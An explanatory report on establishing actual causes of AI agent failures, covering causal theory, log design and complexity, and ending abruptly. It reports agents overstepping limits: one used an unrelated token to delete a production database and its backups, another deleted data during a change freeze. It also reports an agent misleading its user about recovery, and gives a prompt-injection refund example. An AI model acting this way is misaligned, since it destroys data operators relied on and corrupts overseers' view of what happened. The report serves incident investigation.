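# What records are needed to establish the actual cause of a multi-step AI agent failure

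## What does it mean to ask for the cause of an agent failure?

An AI agent is a computer program that uses a language model to carry out a task through a series of actions, such as searching files, running commands or changing a database. When a run ends in damage, the model is rarely the only contributor. A tool may have supplied false information, a standing rule may have allowed a dangerous command, or a person may have approved it. To name the cause, an investigator needs evidence about the run and a clear definition of "cause". Philosophers and computer scientists have worked on that definition for decades under the name of actual causation. Their definitions determine what an investigator has to find out, and therefore what someone must have recorded before the accident.

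A typical case occurred in April 2026. The founder of PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses, was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for a routine job in a staging environment (a copy of the system for testing). According to Security Boulevard's *Nobody asked AI to delete anything* (2026), the agent hit a credential mismatch, searched unrelated files and found an access token that was intended only for managing web domains but carried full authority over the company's cloud infrastructure. The agent used the token to delete the storage volume that held the production database, the live one customers depended on. The hosting company, Railway, kept the backups on the same volume, so they were deleted too, all within nine seconds.

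A public monitor of AI incidents has an entry on the same event, OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The entry reports a 30-hour outage and attributes the deletion to the agent "misinterpreting a routine task". It describes the same nine-second deletion as the magazine's account but emphasizes the agent's error, whereas the magazine brings in the token and the placement of the backups. More facts about the nine seconds would not necessarily settle which emphasis is right.

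### How an agent run works

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), written by an engineer at OpenAI, describes how the core of the company's coding agent, "the agent loop", works. The program first assembles a prompt, which is all the text the model will receive, from general instructions, a list of the available tools, a description of the working environment and the user's request. The model then produces either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as running a command and reporting the output. If the model requests a tool call, the program carries it out, adds the output to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. The loop repeats until the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool call.

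A single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, and the prompt grows with each one. Every model has a limit on how much text it can handle at once, which engineers call the context window. (In causal theory, "context" has a different meaning, explained below.) When a conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces the accumulated items with a shorter, partly encrypted list. An investigator who reads the steps of a long run in order therefore cannot assume that the model still had the early ones in its prompt when it produced the command that led to the failure.

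The model can only request an operation on a database. The software around it, called the harness or scaffolding, either carries out the request or does not. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, this depends on three kinds of permission rules. A deny rule blocks a call, an ask rule asks a person to approve it, and an allow rule lets it run without approval. Claude Code checks the rules in that order and applies the first match. Instructions in the prompt may change what the model attempts, but not what the rules allow.

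In Claude Code's ordinary manual mode, the approver has to answer a prompt that shows the command, a short description of it and a few options, including "Yes" and, on many prompts, "Yes, and don't ask again". For a shell command, choosing the second option saves an allow rule that also covers future sessions in the same code repository. An answer given on Monday can therefore let a command run on Thursday, when nobody is looking at the screen. Developers who build their own agents on Anthropic's software get a similar sequence of checks. According to Anthropic, an allow rule in that sequence can let a call run before it reaches the step that would consult a person.

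The run produces a trace, the ordered record of its steps with the inputs and outputs of each. The incident record consists of the trace, configurations, snapshots, approvals and documents.

### Four questions under one word

People who ask "what caused it?" after an incident may want to know what happened, what caused this particular outcome, what tends to cause outcomes of this kind, or who is responsible. Answering each of these questions requires different evidence.

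A good trace shows most of what happened and in what order. The agent's own account is a poor substitute. In July 2025, an agent made by Replit deleted a user's database during a freeze on changes. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reports that the agent's replies to the user, Jason Lemkin, included an admission that it had run unauthorized commands and panicked. The agent also appeared to mislead Lemkin about whether the data could be recovered. Such an admission is model output produced after the event, so an investigator has to check it against the commands that actually ran.

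Philosophers have long distinguished between causing a particular outcome and tending to cause outcomes of that kind. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) illustrates the difference with smoking. "Smoking causes lung cancer" is a statement of general causation, also called type causation, while the claim that David's thirty years of heavy smoking caused his cancer last year is a statement of actual causation, or token causation. Halpern also gives the example of a car accident caused by faulty brakes, and not by the pouring rain or the driver's drunkenness. Rain and drunkenness make accidents more likely, and both were present, but in this example neither caused the crash.

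Agent failures are hard to investigate because something that makes failures more likely in general may not have caused a particular one. Over-powerful access tokens are dangerous in general, and one could show this by running many agents with and without them and counting the deletions. That would not establish that the token mattered in a given run, because the agent might have had another way to reach the same database. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) offer a framework that helps investigators move from general risks to the causes of a particular incident. They sort possible contributors into system factors (training data, the developer's standing instructions, scaffolding), contextual factors (the task, the tools, the information that reaches the agent) and cognitive errors, such as a misread request. In their view, an incident results from a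 chain that may involve all three. They use the framework to generate hypotheses and link each kind to the material needed to test it: activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools. They note that public incident databases seldom hold that material, because reporting is voluntary and much of it is sensitive.

General causation is also better defined than actual causation. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026), a mathematical paper on causality, notes that every existing framework defines general causation precisely, while a universal definition of actual causation "has been elusive". The next section covers the most influential proposed definitions, those of Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl.

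Responsibility is a separate question from causation. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) studies settings in which several decision-makers act in turn on incomplete information. It distinguishes actual causality, which identifies the actions that were critical to an outcome, from responsibility attribution, which measures how responsible each decision-maker is for it. Blame also depends on what a party knew. An approver who accepted a deletion because the screen described the target as a test database may have helped cause the loss but deserve little blame for it.

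Even people who agree on all the facts may name different causes. In *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2011) imagine a serious traffic accident. A traffic engineer blames the design of the road, an educator the driver's poor training, a sociologist the pub near the highway, and a psychologist the driver's recent breakup. Halpern and Hitchcock consider all four answers reasonable and attribute the difference to the choice of variables. The PocketOS accounts differ similarly. A security engineer will focus on the token, the hosting company's customers on the backups, and a model developer on the moment the model searched for a credential instead of stopping to ask.

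### A deleted database

From here on, this report uses an invented incident that is simpler than the real ones. An engineer tells an agent to remove unused test databases. The agent looks up each database in a tool registry, which lists the purpose of every database the company has. The registry wrongly labels a production database, "orders", as a test database, and the model issues a command to delete it. A gate, which is a small program between the model and the databases, runs a command if either a permission rule allows it or an approver accepts it. In this run, a rule allows the command and an approver also accepts it, so the gate runs it and the company loses the data in "orders".

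Five variables describe the run. Each takes the value 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not.

| Variable | Event |
|---|---|
| L | The registry labels the production database as a test database |
| M | The model issues the delete command |
| P | A permission rule allows the command |
| A | An approver accepts the command |
| D | The company loses the database |

An ordinary log of the run might look like this:

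```
09:14:02  task      remove unused test databases
09:14:05  registry  orders: label = test
09:14:09  model     command: delete database orders
09:14:41  gate      rule 7 (agent may delete databases): allow
09:14:41  gate      approver dana: accept
09:14:41  result    orders: deleted
```

The log is accurate and includes all five events, but nobody can tell from it whether the rule or the approver let the command through. The last three lines have the same time because this gate writes them together when it closes a request, so nobody can infer the order of events from the order of those lines.

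Suppose the engineers built the gate to apply a matching rule immediately and to wait for a person only when no rule matches, though it notifies the approver either way. Then rule 7 released the command, the database was gone within a second, and Dana's answer half a minute later had no effect. Suppose instead that they built the gate to hold each command for up to a minute while a person considers it, and to apply the rule only if no acceptance arrives. Then Dana's answer released the command, and rule 7 was not used. Both gates run a command if either a rule or a person allows it, and in this incident both would have written the same six lines.

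Real logs can contain less than this one. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* include a format, still in development, for recording the execution of a tool. The format has fields for the tool's name, type and description, the call's identifier, the arguments and the result, but none for the rule or person that allowed the call. The arguments and result are optional, and by default the recording software should leave out the model's instructions, inputs and outputs because they are bulky and often sensitive. A log with only the default fields would lack both gate lines and might lack the name of the deleted database.

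Claude Code can export something closer to what the investigator wants. Anthropic's *Monitoring usage* explains that the program logs an event for each permission decision, including the decision's source. In an interactive session, one source value marks a one-time "Yes" from the user, another marks "Yes, and don't ask again", and "config" marks a call that went through or failed automatically. These values would distinguish Dana's answer from rule 7. But "config" covers project settings, personal rules, company policy, the current permission mode, inherently safe tools, and permission a person granted earlier in the session, and the event doesn't record which of these applied. A call may therefore appear automatic even though it ran only because a person had approved it earlier.

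### The run as a set of equations

An investigator needs more than a list of events to reason about what would have happened otherwise. The standard tool is the structural causal model, which consists of variables and equations relating them. Halpern divides the variables into exogenous ones, whose values come from outside the model, and endogenous ones, each of which has an equation giving its value in terms of the other variables. A setting of the exogenous variables is called a context. If no variable influences itself through a loop, the equations have exactly one solution in each context.

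For the deleted database, two equations carry the story:

M = L

D = M AND (P OR A)

Under the first, the model issues the delete command exactly when the registry has the wrong label. Under the second, the company loses the database exactly when the model issues the command and the rule or the approver, or both, let it pass. The context sets the values of L, P and A, which are all 1 in this run. So M is 1, and D is 1 AND (1 OR 1), which is 1.

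Halpern and Hitchcock compare the equals sign in these equations to assignment in a programming language, where the right-hand side determines the left and not the reverse. Low air pressure lowers a barometer's reading, but pushing the needle up does not change the weather. Similarly, stopping the model would not have corrected the registry.

M = L is also a simplification, since a language model's output is partly random. Triantafyllou and colleagues handle randomness by writing each action as a fixed function of the information available to the decision-maker and a noise variable, which they count as part of the context. If the noise is held at its value from this run, the model's choice depends only on the label, and M = L expresses that dependence. Whether the real model would have behaved this way is a factual question that an investigator could get wrong.

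We compute a counterfactual from the equations using an operation called an intervention. To find what would have happened if the registry had carried the right label, we replace the equation for L with L = 0, leave everything else unchanged, including the rest of the context, and solve again. M is now 0, because M = L, so D is 0 AND (1 OR 1), which is 0. If the label had been right, the company would still have its orders, even though the rule and the approver would both have allowed the deletion.

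According to Halpern and Hitchcock, the choice of variables in such a model is partly subjective, but the world then determines which equations are correct. This is because the equations describe the results of interventions, which an investigator can in principle check. An investigator who writes D = M AND (P OR A) is making a claim about the gate that a test with a harmless database could refute.

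The equations do not record what actually happened. In Halpern and Hitchcock's example, a forest burns if either lightning strikes or an arsonist drops a match. The equation for the fire is the same whether the lightning started it, the arsonist did, or the forest never burned. The equation for D likewise holds for both of the gates described above. Adding the values from the log does not distinguish the gates either, since all five variables equal 1 under both. To tell them apart, the investigator would have to add a variable for which yes released the command, but the six-line log does not contain the information needed to set its value.

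## When does one event in a run count as an actual cause?

The simplest test of causation is the but-for test, which lawyers also call the *sine qua non* test. An event is a but-for cause of an outcome if both occurred and changing that event alone would have prevented the outcome. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (Beckers, 2020) says that many legal texts still officially endorse the test, although it has long been known to fail as a general definition.

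In the deleted-database incident, the wrong label passes the but-for test, as the intervention on L showed. So does the model's command, because D is 0 whenever M is 0. Neither permission passes, even though the command needed at least one of them to run. Without the rule (P = 0), D is 1 AND (0 OR 1), which is 1, because the approver's acceptance still lets the command through. Without the acceptance (A = 0), D is 1 AND (1 OR 0), which is also 1, because the rule still allows the command. The author of rule 7 and Dana, who accepted the command, can each correctly say that the other's permission was enough.

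Philosophers call this overdetermination, when two or more events are each sufficient for the outcome, so removing only one changes nothing. Software for diagnosing agent failures can have the same problem. *CausalFlow* (2026) presents a tool inspired by Halpern and Pearl's work, but its test is close to but-for. The tool replaces one step of a failed run, re-executes the later steps, and counts the original step as responsible if the final outcome changes. Anyone who applied that test to the rule and the approval, one at a time, would conclude that neither was responsible.

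### The Halpern-Pearl definition

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition of actual cause in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern simplified it in 2015, and his book *Actual Causality* (2016) discusses all three versions. The 2015 version keeps the but-for test but lets us hold some other facts of the run fixed at their actual values while we change the candidate cause.

To state it exactly, let K be the causal model, u the context and φ the outcome. The expression (K, u) ⊨ φ means that φ is true when we solve the equations of K in context u. The expression [X ← x′]φ means that φ is true after an intervention that sets X to x′. X can be one variable or several. Then X = x is an actual cause of φ in (K, u) if three conditions hold:

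AC1. (K, u) ⊨ (X = x) and (K, u) ⊨ φ.

AC2. There is a set W of other variables, with actual values w, and a different setting x′ of X, such that (K, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ.

AC3. No smaller part of X satisfies AC1 and AC2.

AC1 requires that the candidate cause and the outcome both occurred. A dangerous-looking permission rule in the configuration file cannot have caused the deletion if nobody had switched it on.

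AC2, the main condition, requires that the outcome would not have occurred if X had been changed to an alternative setting x′ while the variables in W stayed as they were. If W is empty, this is the but-for test, so every but-for cause is also an actual cause. W and x′ together are called a witness because they show why X counts as a cause.

AC3 excludes unnecessary events from a cause. Halpern points out that without this condition, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause of the fire.

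In the five-variable model, L and M each satisfy AC2 with nothing held fixed. P alone fails AC2. Holding any of the actual facts L = 1, M = 1 and A = 1 fixed doesn't make the deletion depend on the rule, because A is 1 whether or not we hold it fixed. A alone fails for the same reason, since P is 1. But if we change P and A together, D is 1 AND (0 OR 0), which is 0. The pair satisfies AC2, and it satisfies AC3 because neither P nor A satisfies AC2 alone. The rule and the approval are therefore one joint cause, and each is "part of a cause". Beckers (2021) reports in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* that Halpern's book suggests treating "part of a cause" as what people ordinarily mean by "cause".

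*Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani, 2025) translates causal models into games and proves that a group's choices caused an outcome exactly when the group had a strategy to prevent it, provided that the other agents act as the model prescribes. This offers another way to read a joint cause. Dana and the author of rule 7 could have saved the database together, but neither could have done it alone.

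Halpern applies the definition to the forest fire described earlier. If either the lightning or the arsonist's match alone would have burned the forest, the two are a joint cause. If the fire needed both, each is a cause by itself. He considers this distinction an advantage of the 2015 version. If a gate required both a matching rule and an approval, each would likewise be a cause by itself, and either party could have stopped the deletion.

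### What changed between versions

The 2001 version let the variables in W take values other than their actual ones. If we suppose that Dana had refused, the deletion would have depended on the rule, so the rule alone counts as a cause. By the same reasoning, the approval alone counts as a cause too. Since such suppositions can make almost anything look relevant, Halpern and Pearl added a second requirement. With X at its actual value, the outcome must still occur when W takes the supposed values, even if we also return any of the remaining variables to their actual values.

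That requirement proved too weak. In a counterexample that Mark Hopkins and Pearl published in 2003, a prisoner dies if one man loads a gun and a second man fires it, or if a third man loads and fires his own gun. The first man loads, the second never fires, and the third shoots the prisoner. Under the 2001 version, the first man's loading is a cause of the death. The equivalent for an agent would be a powerful access token in a file it never opens, when it deletes the database by another route. The 2005 version excludes such cases by requiring the outcome to occur even when only some of the variables in W take their supposed values.

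The 2015 version drops the suppositions and allows W to take only its actual values. Halpern proved that anything that is part of a cause under this version is a cause under both earlier ones, so it is the strictest of the three. It has become a common starting point for new work. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025), for example, adopts it as the simplest to state and the easiest to work with. The restriction also helps anyone designing a log, because every value the test holds fixed occurred in the run, so a log could have recorded it.

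### Adding the step between permission and deletion

To represent which permission released the command, we add two variables. R is 1 if the gate runs the command on the rule's authority, and H is 1 if it runs the command on the approver's. For the gate that applies a matching rule immediately, the equations are:

R = M AND P

H = M AND A AND NOT R

D = R OR H

In this run R is 1, H is 0 and D is 1. For every combination of L, P and A, the new equations give the same D as the old ones.

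The permission rule is nevertheless a cause by itself. If we switch off the rule, R becomes 0, but H becomes 1 because Dana's acceptance now takes effect, and the company still loses the database. So P still fails the but-for test. But H was 0 in the actual run, and AC2 allows us to hold it there. With P = 0 and H fixed at 0, D is 0 OR 0, which is 0.

Without Dana's acceptance, H stays at 0, R stays at 1, and the database is still deleted. Holding other variables at their actual values makes no difference, because those values all either contribute to the deletion or don't affect it. A is not part of a larger cause either. Any group of changes that prevents the deletion must stop R, so it must include L, M, P or R. Each of these is already a cause alone, so AC3 excludes A from the group.

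For the other gate, which waits for a person first, we swap the roles, so H = M AND A, and R = M AND P AND NOT H. The results for the three models follow.

| Event | Five-variable model | Rule released the command | Approver released the command |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, wrong label | cause | cause | cause |
| M, delete command | cause | cause | cause |
| P, permission rule | joint cause with A | cause | not a cause |
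| A, acceptance | joint cause with P | not a cause | cause |

Philosophers use the term "preemption" for cases where one event brings about the outcome before a backup can take effect. In the standard example, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. A model with only the two throws and the shattering treats the children alike, just as the five-variable model treats the rule and the approver alike. Halpern and Pearl solved this by adding variables for "Suzy's rock hits" and "Billy's rock hits". If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit and cancel Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. No actual fact, when held fixed, makes the shattering depend on Billy's throw, so his throw is not a cause.

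With the first gate, rule 7 plays Suzy's role and Dana plays Billy's. One more field in the log, such as "released by: rule 7", would have supplied the values R = 1 and H = 0 and made it clear that the apparent overdetermination was preemption. If the gate had instead combined the two permissions without giving either priority, the overdetermination would have been real, and no field could have named the one that released the command. The next section covers how to choose the intermediate variables a model needs.

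The definition allows a loss to have several actual causes. With the rule-first gate, L, M, P and R are all causes of the loss. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) seeks a narrower answer, using the example of a customer-support agent that reads a message containing a hidden instruction, decides to give a refund and then calls the refund tool. Shah considers it a category error to blame the tool call, because it only carried out a decision made one step earlier. Under the Halpern-Pearl definition, the decision and the call are both causes if the refund depended on both. Choosing the decision over the call requires a further standard, such as where a repair would be most useful or who was responsible.

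### Chains of dependence

The modern debate goes back to the philosopher David Lewis, who proposed in 1973 that an event causes an outcome if a chain of dependences connects them. One event depends on another if it would not have happened without the other. An event can therefore be a cause even when the outcome does not depend on it directly.

Chains of dependence can handle some cases of preemption. Suppose that the rule-first gate discards the approver's request as soon as the rule matches, and only then sends the command to the database server. If the sending had failed, nothing else would have deleted the data. The loss therefore depends on the sending, the sending depends on the rule's match, and the match depends on the rule. But if Dana's acceptance remains available until the moment of deletion, as Billy's rock remains in the air until the bottle breaks, the loss doesn't depend on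 any event on the rule's side, so the chain is incomplete. Beckers and others call the first case early preemption and the second late preemption.

Chains also produce implausible causes because they make causation transitive, so if C causes D and D causes E, then C causes E. Suppose the company's software takes a snapshot of any database labeled "test" before a cleanup. The wrong label on "orders" then triggers both the delete command and the snapshot, and the snapshot saves the data. The snapshot depended on the label, and the data's survival depended on the snapshot, so the chain rule counts the wrong label as a cause of the data's survival. But with the right label, there would have been no delete command and the data would not have been in danger.

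Under the 2015 definition, the label is a cause here too. If we hold the delete command fixed and correct the label, the snapshot disappears along with the data. Halpern discusses a case with the same structure from the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock. A bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's coffee, and an assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there. All three versions of the definition make the antidote a cause of the victim's survival, and Halpern accepts that this is unreasonable.

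His remedy, developed with Hitchcock, adds a ranking of situations by how normal they are. A witness counts only if the situation it describes is at least as normal as what actually happened. The witness in which the bodyguard withholds the antidote and the assassin poisons the coffee anyway doesn't count, because that situation would contradict the assassin's plan. In the snapshot case, we can similarly reject a situation in which the registry has the right label and the model still tries to delete the production database.

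### When the equations match but the verdicts differ

The philosopher Ned Hall raised a more general objection in 2007. Two situations can have the same equations and the same values while people judge their causes differently. In a simpler version of the coffee story, the assassin decides not to add poison. The bodyguard adds the antidote anyway, and the victim lives. Most people deny that the antidote caused the survival. But the victim survives if there is no poison OR there is an antidote, and both conditions hold. The deleted database has the same structure, P OR A, yet most people would say that the rule and the approval both had something to do with the loss.

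Any definition that uses only equations and values must treat these two cases the same way. Under the 2001 and 2005 versions, the antidote is a full cause. Under the 2015 version, it is only part of a joint cause with the assassin's restraint. Halpern calls this "not so unreasonable", since the victim would have died if both had been different, but he acknowledges that intuitions may vary.

Normality can distinguish the two cases. The witness for the antidote is a situation with poison and no antidote, which Halpern considers arguably neither more nor less normal than the actual one, so it fails the requirement. The witness for the deletion is a situation in which no rule allows an agent to delete a production database and the approver refuses the request. At most companies that would be more normal than what happened, so the joint cause still counts as a cause. Under this reply, the equations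 and the trace are no longer enough. An investigator also has to know the company's policies and ordinary practice, and investigators who disagree about those may disagree about the cause.

Hall proposed his own definition, the H-account, under which we may alter variables off the path from cause to effect, but every variable on the path must keep its actual value. An example from Halpern and Pearl makes this look too strict. Two people vote for a measure that needs one vote, and a machine counts the votes before the result is announced. To show that one vote mattered, we have to remove the other, which lowers the machine's count from two to one. The count is on the path, so the H-account forbids this change, and neither voter is a cause under the H-account. It would also rule out both the rule and the approver if a gate added up permissions and ran the command when the total was at least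 one, but adding a counter should not make an analysis miss both causes.

### Necessary parts of sufficient sets

The legal scholar Richard Wright developed another alternative to the but-for test, called the NESS test ("necessary element of a sufficient set"). Under this test, a condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that together suffice for the outcome but would not suffice without that condition. The command and the rule together suffice for the deletion, and the command alone does not, so the rule is a cause. The same argument applies to the approval, so the rule and the approval are two separate causes under the NESS test, rather than one joint cause as under the 2015 definition.

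The NESS test's result depends on what "sufficient" means. Halpern objected in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) that the test, as stated, doesn't define the word, and that a good definition requires causal models. Beckers supplied one in a 2020 paper by treating each structural equation as a collection of causal laws. Under his definition, the test traces the deletion in the rule-first gate to R, and R to the command and the rule. None of these steps requires Dana's acceptance. The NESS test and the 2015 definition therefore disagree about the five-variable model but agree once R and H are added to it.

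Beckers also objects to how the field has developed. Researchers find an example where the latest definition gives an odd result, then adjust the definition. He argues that this cannot settle anything because "there are too many examples and even more intuitions". His 2021 paper instead combines six meanings of causal sufficiency with two of necessity, which yields twelve definitions. One is equivalent to Halpern's 2015 version, so that version, unlike the 2001 and 2005 versions, can be read as a form of the NESS idea.

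Beckers prefers another of the twelve definitions. Roughly, X = x causes the outcome if X = x and some set of other conditions are together sufficient for the outcome along a particular network of variables, and if some other value of X, under the same conditions, would not be sufficient along any part of that network. He tests this definition mainly on Halpern and Pearl's own examples, using their intuitions rather than his own, and finds that it does better than their definitions.

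The definition of actual cause is still disputed. *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus* (2025) returns to something near the but-for test, but in a richer logical language for sequences of actions. *A Non-Interventionist Approach to Causal Reasoning based on Lewisian Counterfactuals* (2025) keeps Halpern's notion of cause and proves that Lewis-style counterfactuals can express it without interventions. According to *Counterfactual Spaces*, some authors now argue for accepting several concepts of actual causation instead of searching for one. The definitions often agree about a sufficiently detailed model, so in many cases an investigator can work without settling the dispute. Because they sometimes disagree, any report that names a cause should still say which definition it used.

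### One complete record, two answers

Triantafyllou and colleagues give an example in which every fact is known but the definitions still conflict. A bodyguard can put an antidote in the victim's water or wine. An assassin watches and then poisons whichever drink has no antidote. The bodyguard chooses the water, the assassin poisons the wine, and the victim dies.

Of the two choices, only the assassin's is a but-for cause. Poison in the water would have been harmless, but if the bodyguard had put the antidote in the wine, the assassin would have poisoned the water. Under the Halpern-Pearl definition, the bodyguard's choice is also a cause, because the victim lives if we keep the poison in the wine and move the antidote there. Triantafyllou and colleagues consider this wrong because the bodyguard had no control over the outcome. They add that ranking situations by normality does not fix the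 problem. If having the poison and antidote in the same drink is less normal than having them in different drinks, given the assassin's intent, then nothing counts as a cause under the definition extended with this ranking.

This disagreement is about whether we may hold a later agent's action fixed when that agent would have acted differently, so more log entries would not resolve it. The question often arises in systems of several AI agents. For example, a monitoring agent might lock one of two databases, and a compromised agent that sees the lock might then delete the other. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on such systems, describes work showing that an agent's action often affects the outcome through the later responses of other agents.

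Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a definition based on each agent's information state, the information the agent uses to choose its action at a given moment. The definition starts from a minimal set of actions that, if changed together, would have prevented the outcome. An action in that set belongs to the cause if the agent would have had the same information when it acted in the changed run. If its information would have been different, the action belongs to the contingency, the accompanying changes that are not causes. In the poisoning case, changing the assassin's action is enough, so the set doesn't include the bodyguard's action.

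The sorting matters when an agent would have tried again. Suppose an agent deletes a database at step 5 and, finding it gone, does nothing at step 6. Had it not acted at step 5, it would have found the database intact and deleted it at step 6, so we have to change both steps to save the data. A but-for analysis therefore absurdly counts the agent's inaction at step 6 as part of the cause. Under the new definition, step 5 is the cause and step 6 is only a contingency, because changing step 5 would have changed what the agent saw at step 6. The Halpern-Pearl definition reaches the same conclusion by holding the inaction at step 6 fixed.

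To see how often the definitions differ, the researchers simulated a team version of the card game Goofspiel, in which two agents play against two opponents, and looked for the plays that caused the agents not to win. In most runs where the agents took 12 actions in total, the Halpern-Pearl definition treated at least two actions as parts of causes even though the player's information would have been different, and the but-for test did so for at least three. Even the new definition found 19 combinations of a cause with its witness in one short game, a scoreless draw in which each agent made five plays, so a complete record may not reveal a single root cause.

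For a language-model agent, the information state is roughly the contents of the prompt when the agent acted. To apply the 2022 definition, an investigator therefore needs not only a list of actions but also a record of what was in the prompt at each step, after any condensing.

### The cost of searching a long run

Even with a complete model and an agreed definition, finding the causes can take a lot of computation. Halpern proved that deciding whether a single event is an actual cause under the 2015 version is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed witness quickly by solving the equations once, but nobody knows a method that finds a witness quickly in every case. A run with 1,000 yes-or-no variables, each of which could be held fixed or left free, offers 2^1000 choices of W, a number with 302 digits. Joint causes require a further check that no smaller group of events is enough. Under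 the 2001 and 2005 versions, the problem falls into complexity classes that computer scientists believe are harder still.

These are worst cases, and real models are often much easier. *From Checking to Inference* (Ibrahim and Pretschner, 2020) translated the 2015 definition into optimization problems for standard solvers. The resulting programs could check a proposed cause in models of up to about 8,200 variables within roughly 100 seconds. Finding a cause without a proposal was slower, but it succeeded for 63 of 67 questions about large models before memory ran out. A 95-factor model of the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen took less than a second.

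Length alone therefore does not make a run of several thousand steps impossible to analyze. The more serious obstacle is that Ibrahim and Pretschner's method requires yes-or-no variables and an equation for each one. Nobody can write down the equation that turns a long prompt into a language model's next command, so an investigator can only run the model to find out what command it gives.

*Searching for Actual Causes* (Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles, 2025) offers algorithms that fit this situation better. They need some way to test whether a given set of changes would prevent the outcome, such as a simulator, but they don't need equations. One algorithm also uses a map of which variables depend directly on which others, and works backward from the outcome. On a 113-variable model of ten attackers trying to steal an encryption key, this algorithm found every cause in about 1.2 seconds, using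 some 60,000 tests. The tests were fast because each one only evaluated a few simple formulas. If each had required re-running an AI agent for one minute, the search would have taken about six weeks.

In experiments on 300 small random models, the backward-working algorithm found exactly the right causes every time when the map was correct. Adding one or two false dependences per variable didn't change the answers but increased the number of tests. Removing up to one real dependence per variable reduced the share of fully solved models to 40%, and removing up to two reduced it to 14%. It is therefore safer to record an input that may not have influenced a step than to leave out one that did.

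Tools for language-model agents usually limit the number of experiments by changing one step at a time. A run of 1,000 steps then needs 1,000 experiments, or several times that if the investigator repeats each one to allow for randomness. But this is the but-for test again, so it can miss causes when the failure is overdetermined. Shah addresses interactions between steps by averaging each step's contribution over many combinations of the others. Testing every combination would again take exponential time, so his program samples them within a fixed budget.

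In *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs*, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023) built a search for causes that works with a limited amount of computation and tested it on three card games. When they could not infer the context from the recorded moves, a good approximation of the right answer was sometimes impossible even with unlimited computing power.

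## How can one tell that a log is too thin to settle the cause?

An investigator can have an agreed definition of cause and unlimited computing power and still get no answer. The Halpern-Pearl definition gives a verdict for a causal model K in a context u, and a log contains neither of these. It contains the values of some variables, and the investigator has to work out the rest from whatever people know about the system. Often more than one model fits. This suggests a test:

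A log settles whether X = x caused the outcome if and only if every pair (K, u) that fits the log and the system's known design gives the same answer.

If two such pairs lead to different answers, the log is too thin for that question, however long it is. This test is an inference from the definition of actual cause, not a rule that Halpern and Pearl stated. The log can leave several models open as long as they all lead to the same answer about the event in question. A log can therefore be good enough for one candidate cause and too thin for another.

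Researchers in causal inference call a similar idea identifiability. An effect is identifiable if every model that satisfies the assumptions and matches the data gives the effect the same value. If two such models give different values, collecting more data of the same kind won't show which is right. These researchers usually have data on many cases, such as thousands of patients, whereas an incident investigator has one run.

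### Several models behind one log

Suppose the investigator of the deleted database has the six-line log and a design document, which states only that the gate runs a command if a rule allows it or an approver accepts it. The log and the document are consistent with a rule-first gate, a person-first gate and a gate that gives neither permission priority. As the previous section showed, Dana's acceptance is not a cause under the first, is a cause by itself under the second and is part of a joint cause under the third. The log therefore fails the test for both the acceptance and rule 7.

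The delete command passes, because with any of these gates the database would have survived without the command. The wrong label is harder to judge. The causal models so far all contain the equation M = L, but the log shows only that the registry's reply came before the command. The AI model might have chosen "orders" anyway, because nobody had queried that database for a month. The equation M = 1 would then be correct, and the label would be irrelevant. Both equations fit the log equally well. Choosing between them requires running the AI model again with the right label, which takes the saved inputs and settings covered in the next section.

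Even more models would fit the log without the design document. For example, a gate that required both permissions, with D = M AND P AND A, would have written the same six lines, in which case the rule and the acceptance would each be a cause by itself. Documentation can thus rule out models, as extra log entries can. If the investigator obtains the gate's source code and finds that it applies matching rules immediately, the equations give R = 1 and H = 0 even though the log has no "released by" field.

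*Designing Accountable Systems* (Kacianka and Pretschner, 2021) presents a simplified model of the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. The model's variables include whether Uber's software, the emergency brake in Volvo's chassis and the safety driver each tried to change the car's course. In the run the paper analyzes, none of them did. The driver's inaction was a cause if the driver could take over at any time, because an evasive maneuver would have prevented the collision, but not if the car's design gave the driver no influence. A log of only those three values fits both designs, so it can't settle whether the driver's inaction was a cause.

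They call a system transparent if a causal model of it is available and it logs enough data to set the model's context after an event. The model's equations then give every other value, so in principle the system doesn't have to log those. For the gate, the context may include timing. If the gate waits one minute for a person, the investigator needs to know whether Dana answered within that minute. Calculating values from source code also assumes that the program worked as written. Only a recorded value could reveal a bug or show that the company was running a different version.

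Kacianka and Pretschner also use causal models to justify leaving data out of a log. In the design without driver influence, Uber's decisions affect the car's course through both the software and the emergency brake. Measuring the software's own effect requires separating it from the brake's, and by the back-door criterion, logging either Uber's decision or the state of the brake is enough to do this. Leaving out the other saves storage and, where the data are sensitive, protects privacy. But the criterion applies to general effects, and finding the actual cause of one crash with the Halpern-Pearl test may require holding the brake at its actual value. An investigation can therefore still need a field that is redundant for measuring general effects.

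### Choosing the variables

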